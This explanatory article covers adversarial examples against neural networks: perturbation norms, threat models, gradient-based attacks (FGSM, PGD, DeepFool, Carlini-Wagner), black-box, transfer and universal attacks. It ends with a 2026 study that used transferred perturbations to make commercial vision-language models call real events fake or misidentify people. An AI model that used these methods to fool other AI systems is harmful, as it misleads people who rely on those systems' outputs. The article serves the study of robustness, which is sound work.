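# Adversarial tests of neural networks and why intuitions about robustness fail

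## Why a well-trained network was expected to be stable

An adversarial example is an input constructed, usually by optimisation, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer when the right one is clear. In the standard case, a program changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that recognised the object in the original now gives a different answer. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, although Battista Biggio's group published similar attacks slightly earlier that year. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that, after a decade of work on defences, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

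The finding surprised people because it seems obvious that a network that recognises a cat should still recognise it when the picture changes imperceptibly.

### Images, classifiers and accuracy

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 3,072 numbers. A common size for photographs from the larger ImageNet collection is 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 numbers. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, each image is a point in a space of 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions, and changing the image slightly moves the point a short distance.

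A classifier is a function that takes such a point and returns one of a fixed set of labels. *SDM* (2026), a paper on measuring robustness, writes the network as a function f that turns an input x into K scores, one per label. The network's answer is the label with the highest score. The scores depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are. A common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, which is about 0.01 if that probability is 99% and 4.6 if it is 1%.

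The same calculus works with the weights fixed and the image free to vary. The gradient then gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the image's 3,072 values. From these rates, an attacker can tell which values to raise and which to lower to increase the loss.

Researchers judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on images not used in training. As Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, this practice assumes that training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution. Held-out accuracy improved greatly around 2012. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) reported in *Representation Learning* that a deep network had just cut the best error rate on ImageNet from 26.1% to 15.3%, and Goodfellow dates the first results at "human-level performance" on several benchmarks to about 2013. Before then, he remarks,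 mistakes were so common that few researchers were interested in contrived ones.

Goodfellow also qualifies the comparison with people. Humans are bad at recognizing some of ImageNet's obscure categories, such as the dhole, a wild dog, and the test photographs are rather tidy. When he gave a state-of-the-art vision model his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, it returned only the tag "material", whereas his family could at least tell that it was fruit.

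### Measuring a small change

The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, δ = x′ − x. Two measures of its size, or norms, appear throughout the literature:

- The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any one pixel value.
- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the straight-line distance between the two points, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest settings, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.03 and the L2 norm is about 1.74. If only one value changes, from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1.

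Which norm to use depends on what the measurement is for. Goodfellow compares two norms using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The L2 distance between a certain 4 and a certain 9 is 2.83. Adding uniform noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 legible but moves the image by 4.8, so the L2 norm places the 9 closer to the 4 than the noisy 4 is. The L-infinity norm gives 0.3 for the noise and 1.0 for the change of digit, which correctly ranks the noise as the smaller change. But neither norm measures what people see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer but, for most images, a large one in any Lp norm.

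A test also needs a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest perturbation size it allows. For CIFAR-10 the most common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. The budget is needed because nobody has labelled the altered image. The evaluator reuses the original image's label, so the perturbation must be small enough that the label is still correct. Goodfellow describes it as a misconception that the perturbation has to be imperceptible for its own sake. He would set ε as large as possible without changing the image's true class.

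The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what they know and what they may change. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack). In a white-box attack they have full access to the model's weights, and in a black-box attack they have access only to its outputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist that researchers state the threat model in advance, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

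### What counts as an adversarial example

Take an image x with correct label y. A second image x′ is an adversarial example within the budget ε if it meets two conditions:

argmaxₖ fₖ(x′) ≠ y  and  ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The first condition means that the highest-scoring label is wrong, and the second that x′ lies within the budget, where p is the chosen norm (2 or ∞). Many papers also require that the network classify x correctly. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out an oddity in such definitions. Distance is symmetric, so x could look like the adversarial point when viewed from x′. The correct label y determines which point is adversarial, since the error is wherever the network's answer differs from y.

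Both Goodfellow and Gilmer's group prefer a broader definition, under which any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake counts, whether or not it is close to an original input. The apple in the bag qualifies because Goodfellow looked for a context that would confuse the model. The narrow definition concerns small changes, and it is easy to confuse with some related ideas.

An ordinary test error is a mistake on an image that nobody designed to cause one. These errors occur at roughly the rate expected from held-out accuracy.

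A noisy or corrupted input may look much worse than an adversarial one, but it is made without using the network, whereas an adversarial perturbation is tailored to a classifier. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a test from 15 such corruptions, including fog, motion blur and JPEG artefacts, each at five strengths. Every network is tested on the same corrupted images.

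Some inputs have no single right answer. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) defines an input as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a positive probability given that input. This ambiguity is a property of the task rather than the network, so an image can sit exactly on a network's boundary between "cat" and "dog" even though any competent viewer would see a cat.

According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), standard benchmark attacks make about 10% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid. Some become too warped for people to classify, and others take on visible features of a different animal. These images are still scored against their original labels, so a network that gives a different answer hasn't clearly made a mistake, and one that scored 100% under these attacks would be matching labels that people reject.

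### Average case and worst case

Held-out accuracy is an average over images. Hendrycks and Dietterich set it beside two other quantities, in which P is a probability over test images:

| Quantity | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | P(f(x) = y) | the average over unaltered images |
| Corruption robustness | average over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y) | the average over images and over common kinds of damage |
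| Adversarial robustness | minimum over ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y) | the worst small change, with b as the budget |

Read literally, the last formula describes a search for one perturbation to apply to all images. In practice, researchers choose a separate perturbation for each image, so Carlini and colleagues define the quantity as the average, over test images, of the largest loss attainable within the budget. Gilmer and colleagues stress that this is an average of the worst cases near randomly drawn images, so it gives no guarantee that covers every image the network might meet.

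Most papers report robustness as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after any perturbation within the budget. No one can try every perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better attack could find more errors. Robust accuracy can be far below held-out accuracy. One of the networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined had a held-out accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

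A random sample of a few hundred or a few thousand cases is enough to estimate an average, but it is a poor way to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so random testing will almost certainly not distinguish this system from one that never fails, but someone who deliberately searches for the failure may find it.

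### The argument for stability

The natural expectation can now take the form of an argument:

1. A change too small to see leaves the true category of an image unchanged.
2. A network that is accurate on images it has never seen has learned the categories.
3. So the network will give the changed image the same answer as the original.

Szegedy and colleagues expected a network that generalises well to be robust to small perturbations, reasoning that a small perturbation cannot change what the object is.

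*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for the first premise that does not depend on eyesight. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel value and discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not respond to differences that the camera or the file format would have discarded, at least where the classes are well separated. This argument only covers changes smaller than the storage precision. A budget of 8/255 is eight times larger than that, so at that size the premise depends on people looking at the pictures and agreeing that nothing important has changed. They mostly do agree, except on the invalid images.

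The argument depends more on the second premise. Held-out accuracy is evidence about how a network will do on further images from the same source. Saying that the network has learned the categories is a broader claim about what it would do in general, and a network could score well by using any regularity that happens to track the labels in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this possibility as a "Potemkin village", which looks right on naturally occurring images but is exposed on others. A constructed image is not drawn at random from the test distribution, so to get from accuracy to the conclusion, the argument needs a further assumption about how a network behaves in the space immediately around the images on which it does well.

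This assumption was known as smoothness before anyone reported that it failed. It means that the function to be learned generally takes close values on close inputs. Bengio and colleagues listed it first among the general assumptions that help a machine learn, and called it the "most basic prior", present in most machine learning. But they argued that it was not enough, because a complicated function may have exponentially many ups and downs, and a method that relies only on nearby examples needs examples to map out each of them. Deep networks were expected to generalize further, for instance to the same object seen from another viewpoint, whose image is far away in pixel space.

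Szegedy and colleagues noticed that hoping a network will generalise to distant points assumes that it already generalises to close ones. They stated this assumption formally. For a small enough radius ε around a training image x, the network will assign a high probability to the correct class for any x + r with ‖r‖ < ε. They accepted that this kind of smoothness typically holds for computer vision problems, and noted that many kernel methods, which predict from a new input's similarity to training examples, rely on it. But they reported that it does not hold for deep networks, because they had found counterexamples with a simple optimisation procedure.

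The two formulations differ in two ways. Bengio and colleagues were describing the function to be learned, the true relation between pictures and categories, while Szegedy and colleagues were describing the trained network. However smooth the true relation is, the network may not be, because training compares the two only at the training images. The earlier formulation also includes the word "generally", which allows exceptions, whereas the later one is a worst-case statement that covers every point inside the radius. One way to enforce such a statement is to limit the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input.

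The milder assumption is still used. Sapir (2025), in *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples*, argues that methods as different as decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction all presuppose that close data points are unlikely to have abruptly different outcomes. The 2013 result does not contradict this assumption.

### Four further expectations

People who find the argument natural tend to hold several related beliefs as well.

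One reason to expect stability comes from tests with random noise. If someone adds random noise to an image many times and the network keeps its answer every time, it seems to follow that the network will withstand any change of the same size, because the noise went in many different directions and none of them changed the answer.

Another expectation was that failures would be specific to one network. Training starts from random weights and takes a somewhat different course on each run, so Szegedy and colleagues thought it natural to expect the exact perturbation that fools a network to be an accident of that run. A second network, trained separately and perhaps on other images, would then classify the same perturbed image correctly. An attacker without access to a model would have little to work with.

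A third belief is that a failed attack shows robustness. Carlini and colleagues observe that when the best published attacks fail against a new defence, its developers can easily assume that it works, especially after putting a lot of effort into it.

The last belief is that high average skill rules out simple failures. On this view, a system that outperforms every human expert cannot lose to a trick that a beginner would see through. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) examined this belief using the board game Go because the game looked like an unusually favourable case for it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, was superhuman by a wide margin. It had learned by playing against itself, so training should already have exposed the weaknesses that are easy to find. Go is also a contest by nature, and *Can Go AIs be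 adversarially robust?* (2024) adds that it involves no fundamental trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness. If the belief is right, making a system more capable will also make it robust, with no separate effort.

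## How a small change that fools a network is found

To build an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and uses an optimisation program to change the image. Some researchers look for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer and record its size for each image. Others set a maximum size ε, look for the perturbation within that limit that raises the loss the most, and report robust accuracy, the share of test images the network still classifies correctly.

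### The 2013 search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change. Given an image x with m pixel values and a wrong label l chosen in advance, they wanted to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here r is the perturbation and f(x + r) is the label the network gives to the altered image. The last condition, called a box constraint, keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 so the result is still a valid image.

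The condition on the label is hard to work with. A label stays the same until it suddenly switches, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the label l, which changes smoothly:

minimise c·‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts. If c is too large, the best r is close to zero and the label does not change. If c is too small, the image gets the label l but changes more than it had to. The program therefore repeats the minimisation with different values of c to look for the smallest perturbation that works. For each minimisation, Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. A neural network's loss is not convex, meaning it can have separate dips where the search gets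 stuck, so a smaller perturbation than the one found may also work. With a convex loss, the procedure would find the smallest one.

The search described in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" found a small change that fooled the network for every image tried, in every network tested. The paper shows a set of altered pictures that AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet photographs, all labeled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, two small networks with test errors of about 1.6% fell to 0% accuracy on altered versions of their training images, at average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065.

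These distortions are root-mean-square values, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), so individual pixels can change by more than 0.06. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a distortion of 0.06 is an L2 norm of about 1.7, more than half the 2.83 between the 4 and the 9 in Goodfellow's comparison. The digits remain readable, but the ImageNet pictures are much better evidence that the change can be too small to see.

### One step along the gradient

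Running L-BFGS repeatedly is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single gradient calculation was often enough. Close to the original image, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with pixel value i. Suppose that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The sum is then largest if δᵢ = +ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

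x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the list of rates, and y is the correct label. Every pixel value with a nonzero rate moves by the full budget, and the many small increases in the loss add up.

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, correctly classified a photograph of a panda but labelled an altered version a gibbon. The alteration changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales the pixel values.

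Goodfellow and colleagues also tested logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels to choose between two classes. The fast gradient sign method is exact for this model, because the loss always rises as the weighted sum moves in the wrong direction. They trained the model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% when the method could change each pixel by up to 0.25.

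Deep networks also failed, usually with high confidence. At the same budget, a maxout network, a type of deep network common at the time, misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of altered images at a budget of 0.1, measured on rescaled pixel values.

Changes made with a budget of 0.25 are visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this budget by pointing out that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits easily. The MNIST results therefore concern visible changes that do not matter to a reader, unlike the change to the panda image, which people cannot see.

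### Several smaller steps

The linear approximation becomes less accurate further from the original image, so the sign of a gradient computed at the start may point the wrong way by the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for a fixed budget. The update is

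xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any image that has left the budget to the nearest one inside it. For the L-infinity norm, this just means clipping each pixel value to between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss; "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.

A classifier with two pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that it computes the score

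s = 5.6 − 10x₁ + 100(x₂ − 0.42)²

and answers A if s is positive and B if it is negative. The image is (0.50, 0.40), its correct label is A, and s = 5.6 − 5 + 0.04 = 0.64, so the classifier is right. The budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.06.

The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), rises whenever s falls. The attacker therefore raises a pixel if the derivative of s with respect to it is negative and lowers it if the derivative is positive. The two derivatives are −10 and 200(x₂ − 0.42).

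| Step | Starting image | Derivatives of s | After the step | After projection | New s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.40) | (−10, −4) | (0.56, 0.46) | (0.56, 0.46) | 0.16 |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.46) | (−10, +8) | (0.62, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) | −0.36 |

In step 1, both derivatives are negative, so both pixels go up by 0.06. This is within the budget, so the projection changes nothing. In step 2, the second pixel's derivative is now positive, so that pixel goes back down to 0.40. The first pixel rises to 0.62, which is 0.12 above its original value, so the projection brings it back to 0.60. The score is now negative, and the classifier outputs B.

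The fast gradient sign method fails on the same image. It uses only the derivatives at the starting point, raises both pixels by the full 0.10 and arrives at (0.60, 0.50), where s = 0.24 and the answer is still A. A tester who used only this method would wrongly count the image as robust.

The same thing happens with real networks. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training on a CIFAR-10 network, which means they trained it on adversarial examples generated against its current state. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under 20 steps. An MNIST network trained this way scored 95.6% under the one-step attack and 89.3% under 100 PGD steps repeated from 20 random starting points. The weaker attack can be enough against a network with ordinary training. At a budget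 of 0.3, the one-step method reduced an MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Random starting points are useful because PGD can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but perhaps not the highest within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses. Their evidence is experimental, and they accept that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that such attacks are unlikely to find.

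### More accurate distances

PGD gives no distance to the nearest error. *DeepFool* returned to that question with a faster method than the one from 2013. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the case of a linear classifier with two classes, where the answer depends on the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The boundary between the classes is flat, so the shortest way across is straight towards it:

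r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

A neural network's boundary is curved. DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each rival label k as the difference in scores divided by the norm of the difference in gradients,

|fₖ(x) − f_current(x)| / ‖∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_current(x)‖₂

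and heads for the closest. Because the steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, the method finally enlarges the whole perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

On the two-pixel classifier, two DeepFool steps move the input from (0.50, 0.40) to about (0.560, 0.422), where s is nearly zero. The straight-line distance is 0.064, compared with 0.10 for PGD's perturbation. PGD's is larger because the method allows any change within the budget and does not minimize its size.

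On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, found perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, taking 1.1 seconds per image. The L-BFGS search gave 2.4% but took over 50 seconds, and the fast gradient sign method gave 12% in 0.18 seconds. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average was 0.19%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount and so does badly when perturbations are measured by L2 norm. DeepFool is also not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

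In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven quantities that could be combined with the distance in the 2013 formulation. The best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, which was the usual training loss that most earlier work had used.

Their explanation is that a confident network's probabilities hardly change near the original image. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ there and about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. No single constant can balance distance against a quantity whose slope varies this much. A constant large enough to get the search moving is about a million times too large by the end, so the search moves quickly towards the wrong label regardless of distance.

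Carlini and Wagner therefore used the raw scores Z, which the network computes before converting them into probabilities. For a target label t, they defined

h(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The inner difference is how far the target trails the highest-scoring other label. It becomes negative once the target is ahead, and κ (kappa) sets how large a lead the search should aim for. The complete attack is

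minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · h(x′), with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The program searches over w instead of the pixels. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives valid pixel values and the search needs no clipping. An outer search finds a suitable c.

This attack reached the chosen label for every image tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When any wrong label counted as success, its average L2 distance on ImageNet was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. These distances are also upper bounds, but the nearest errors were clearly closer than earlier methods had indicated.

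Carlini and Wagner also built an L-infinity version. They report that it could give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their results suggest that this slightly overstates the attack's success for the hardest labels, where the largest pixel change averaged about 0.01, or two to three of the 255 brightness steps. The fast gradient sign method reached a randomly chosen target label on 2% of the images, while its repeated version reached it on 99%.

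### Attacks without access to the weights

All these methods need the gradient, which a black-box attacker does not have. If the model returns its scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and comparing the scores. If the model returns only a label, almost every small change leaves the label unchanged.

The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), uses only the model's final answers. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, however different it is from the original. It then tries small random moves along the model's decision boundary and towards the original, keeping only those that leave the answer wrong. The perturbation shrinks as the search continues. On standard image tasks, the final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient-based attacks.

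Later work tried to reduce the number of queries, since a provider may charge for them or notice them. *ADBA* (2024) uses fewer queries to compare two directions in which to change an image. Earlier methods measured exactly how far the image had to move in each direction before the label changed. *ADBA* tries both directions at the same distance. If only one fools the model, that direction is better, and there is no need to measure either distance exactly. *DeltaBound Attack* (2022) works with at most 1,000 queries per attack.

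An attacker can also do without queries during the search by building the adversarial example on a different network and hoping that it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues tested this in 2013. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves with no images in common and trained three small networks:

- Network A learned from the first half.
- Network B also learned from the first half but had different layer sizes.
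- Network C learned from the second half and had the same layer sizes as A.

They then altered the test images until A misclassified all of them, and tested B and C on the same images. They also enlarged the perturbations to an average distortion of 0.1 without changing their direction.

| Change to the test images | Average distortion | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation built for A | 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
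| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Perturbation built for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Two networks that shared no training images were vulnerable in partly the same directions. At its original size, the perturbation raised C's error only from 2.1% on unaltered test images to about 6%, which nearly fits the expectation that failures would be specific to one network. But the enlarged perturbation caused an error of 43%, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. This shared vulnerability would be very unlikely if each direction were an accident of one training run.

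The figure at the original size is probably low because the search looked for the smallest change that fooled A. The images were therefore only just on the wrong side of A's boundary, and C's boundary did not have to be in exactly the same place. The setting κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack can push an image further past the boundary, and they found that such high-confidence examples transferred even to a network with a defence.

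Transfer was stronger in some directions than in others. Enlarged perturbations built for C caused an error of 27% on A, while those built for A caused an error of 43% on C. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 50.0% against seven-step PGD examples built on its own weights, 64.2% against those built on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% against those built on a copy with ordinary training. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the same network may do much worse against an attacker who has its weights.

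### One perturbation for most images

These attacks use a different perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single perturbation could fool a network on most images. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula for adversarial robustness, read literally, describes something close to this single perturbation.

Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a collection of images. If adding v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, it finds the smallest extra change that takes the image across the boundary, adds this to v and projects v back into the budget. It repeats the pass until v changes the label of a large enough share of the images.

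Perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 10 out of 255 per pixel value, changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 other pictures, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed the labels of more than 30% of new images. These percentages count every change of label, including those on images the network had already classified wrongly, so they differ from error rates.

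The perturbations also transferred between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built one for each of six network designs, and when they applied each to the other five, it changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of labels. On GoogLeNet, most of the altered images received one of a few "dominant" labels. The researchers suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many different images.

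Most of the computation for a universal perturbation is done before the attack. The attacker then only has to add the perturbation to each new picture, without computing a gradient or querying the network. However, it fits each image less precisely. The budget of 10/255 is much larger than the smallest perturbations DeepFool finds for individual photographs, although the researchers describe the result as "quasi-imperceptible".

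### Models that read images in 2026

The 2026 measurements by Salvatore and colleagues show that networks trained in the ordinary way are still vulnerable to these attacks. Commercial systems that answer questions about pictures are harder to attack, because outsiders do not have their weights and the systems have learned from far more varied data than ImageNet.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested six such vision-language models in May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They built their perturbations on public CLIP models, which convert pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings and place matching pairs close together. The attack used ordinary PGD, with a budget of 8/255 in most experiments. It moved the altered picture's embedding close to that of a different picture or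 phrase, rather than raising a classification loss, and used several CLIP models at once. The researchers then showed the altered pictures to the commercial models.

In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to match the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the event was real. In another, they altered a photograph of each of ten public figures to resemble each of the other nine, which gave 90 images.

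| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the person shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |

The Gemini row uses Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the events and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the people. The second experiment excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to identify people in photographs. For the models that do identify people, hiding who was in the picture was much easier than making the model name a particular other person.

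These results agree with several studies from 2024 and 2025, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which perturbations built on public CLIP models transferred to commercial systems. In one of them, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues claim a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The technique of building a perturbation on several public models at once and relying on transfer dates from 2016. Zhang's group chose it to show how little an attacker needs, and they regard their success rates as lower bounds, because a real attacker could try many variants and use only those that work. But they selected suitable pictures and targets by hand and used only eight photographs, so the rates do not measure how often an arbitrary picture could be turned into a successful attack.

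The perturbations are also less subtle than the one on the panda. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they are not completely invisible, especially at high resolution, and are quite noticeable in some examples. When the researchers halved the budget to 4/255 in the experiment with public figures, all four models almost never named the chosen person. In another test, that budget was enough to make most of the six models reverse their preference between two smartwatches after the researchers altered the picture of one. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, probably because the models read text well, and photographs of medicine packages needed a budget of 32/255.

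For these systems, the evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than it does for an image classifier whose weights the attacker has. A person still sees the original subject in the altered picture, so the correct answer has not changed, but they may well notice that something is wrong with the image. Zhang and colleagues think that attacks that transfer well between models may inherently require larger changes to the image. They did not test attacks that use the commercial models' own weights. Such attacks might succeed with smaller changes.

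In one test, researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a picture of a woman next to a version altered to match a picture of a man, and Claude described two different people. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT made similar mistakes. When the researchers asked which picture had been manipulated, all three models identified the right one by its visible noise but still did not connect it with the original.

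## Why random noise does not show the worst case

In the 2013 transfer experiment, random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations hardly raised any network's error. A tester who had tried only noise would have judged all three networks stable. But a network can be stable under random noise and still be sensitive to small perturbations chosen to cause errors.

### Four meanings of "smooth"

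The weakest meaning is continuity, which only requires that the output never jumps. A standard network's scores are continuous, so if the correct label has the highest score at some image, it also has the highest score at every image within some distance. But continuity sets no minimum for that distance, which could be a billionth of a brightness step.

"Smooth" can also mean that the slope is small at a particular point. But the slope at a photograph describes only its immediate surroundings, and Carlini and Wagner's measurements showed that the slope can be far larger at the closest adversarial example.

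A small Lipschitz constant rules out such surprises because it limits the slope everywhere. If F(x) is the list of scores for input x, the constant is the smallest L for which

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks that limit this constant, explain that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has one, unless it contains attention layers. But ordinary training does nothing to keep the constant small, and its value is unknown afterwards.

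The argument for stability holds only if the label stays the same for all nearby inputs. The label switches abruptly at the decision boundary, even if the scores behind it change slowly, so stability depends on how far the input is from that boundary.

The decision boundary can be very close to an image. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around a CIFAR-10 image for ResNet-56, an ordinary convolutional network. The margin is the winning class's score minus the runner-up's. It is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, moves each value by about a third of one brightness step.

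### Many small changes that add up

A linear score shows why noise is so unlikely to find the boundary. Let

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and suppose that each of the n input values may change by at most ε. Let m be the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

The fast gradient sign method aligns the perturbation with the weights, so every term pushes the score the same way and the total shift is

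ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

Goodfellow and colleagues gave this derivation in 2014 and pointed out that the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε regardless of the number of inputs, n, while the shift in the score grows in proportion to n.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. Each term is equally likely to help or hurt, so the average shift is zero. Its typical size is its standard deviation,

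ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

which equals εm√n if all the weights have the same size. The aligned change is then √n times as strong as the random one. That is 28 times for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

For example, with 784 weights of size 0.05, a budget of 0.1 and a score 1.0 above the boundary, the aligned perturbation shifts the score by 3.92, so about a quarter of the budget is enough to change the answer. Random signs typically shift it by 0.14. Fewer than one random pattern in a hundred billion would reach the boundary, even though each changes every pixel by the full budget.

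If the weights differ in size, the advantage in the L-infinity norm is smaller. With only 100 nonzero weights, it is at most a factor of 10. In the L2 norm, the advantage is a factor of √n for any weights, because a random direction in n dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. A noise test tries many directions, but almost none of them are close to the one that changes the output most.

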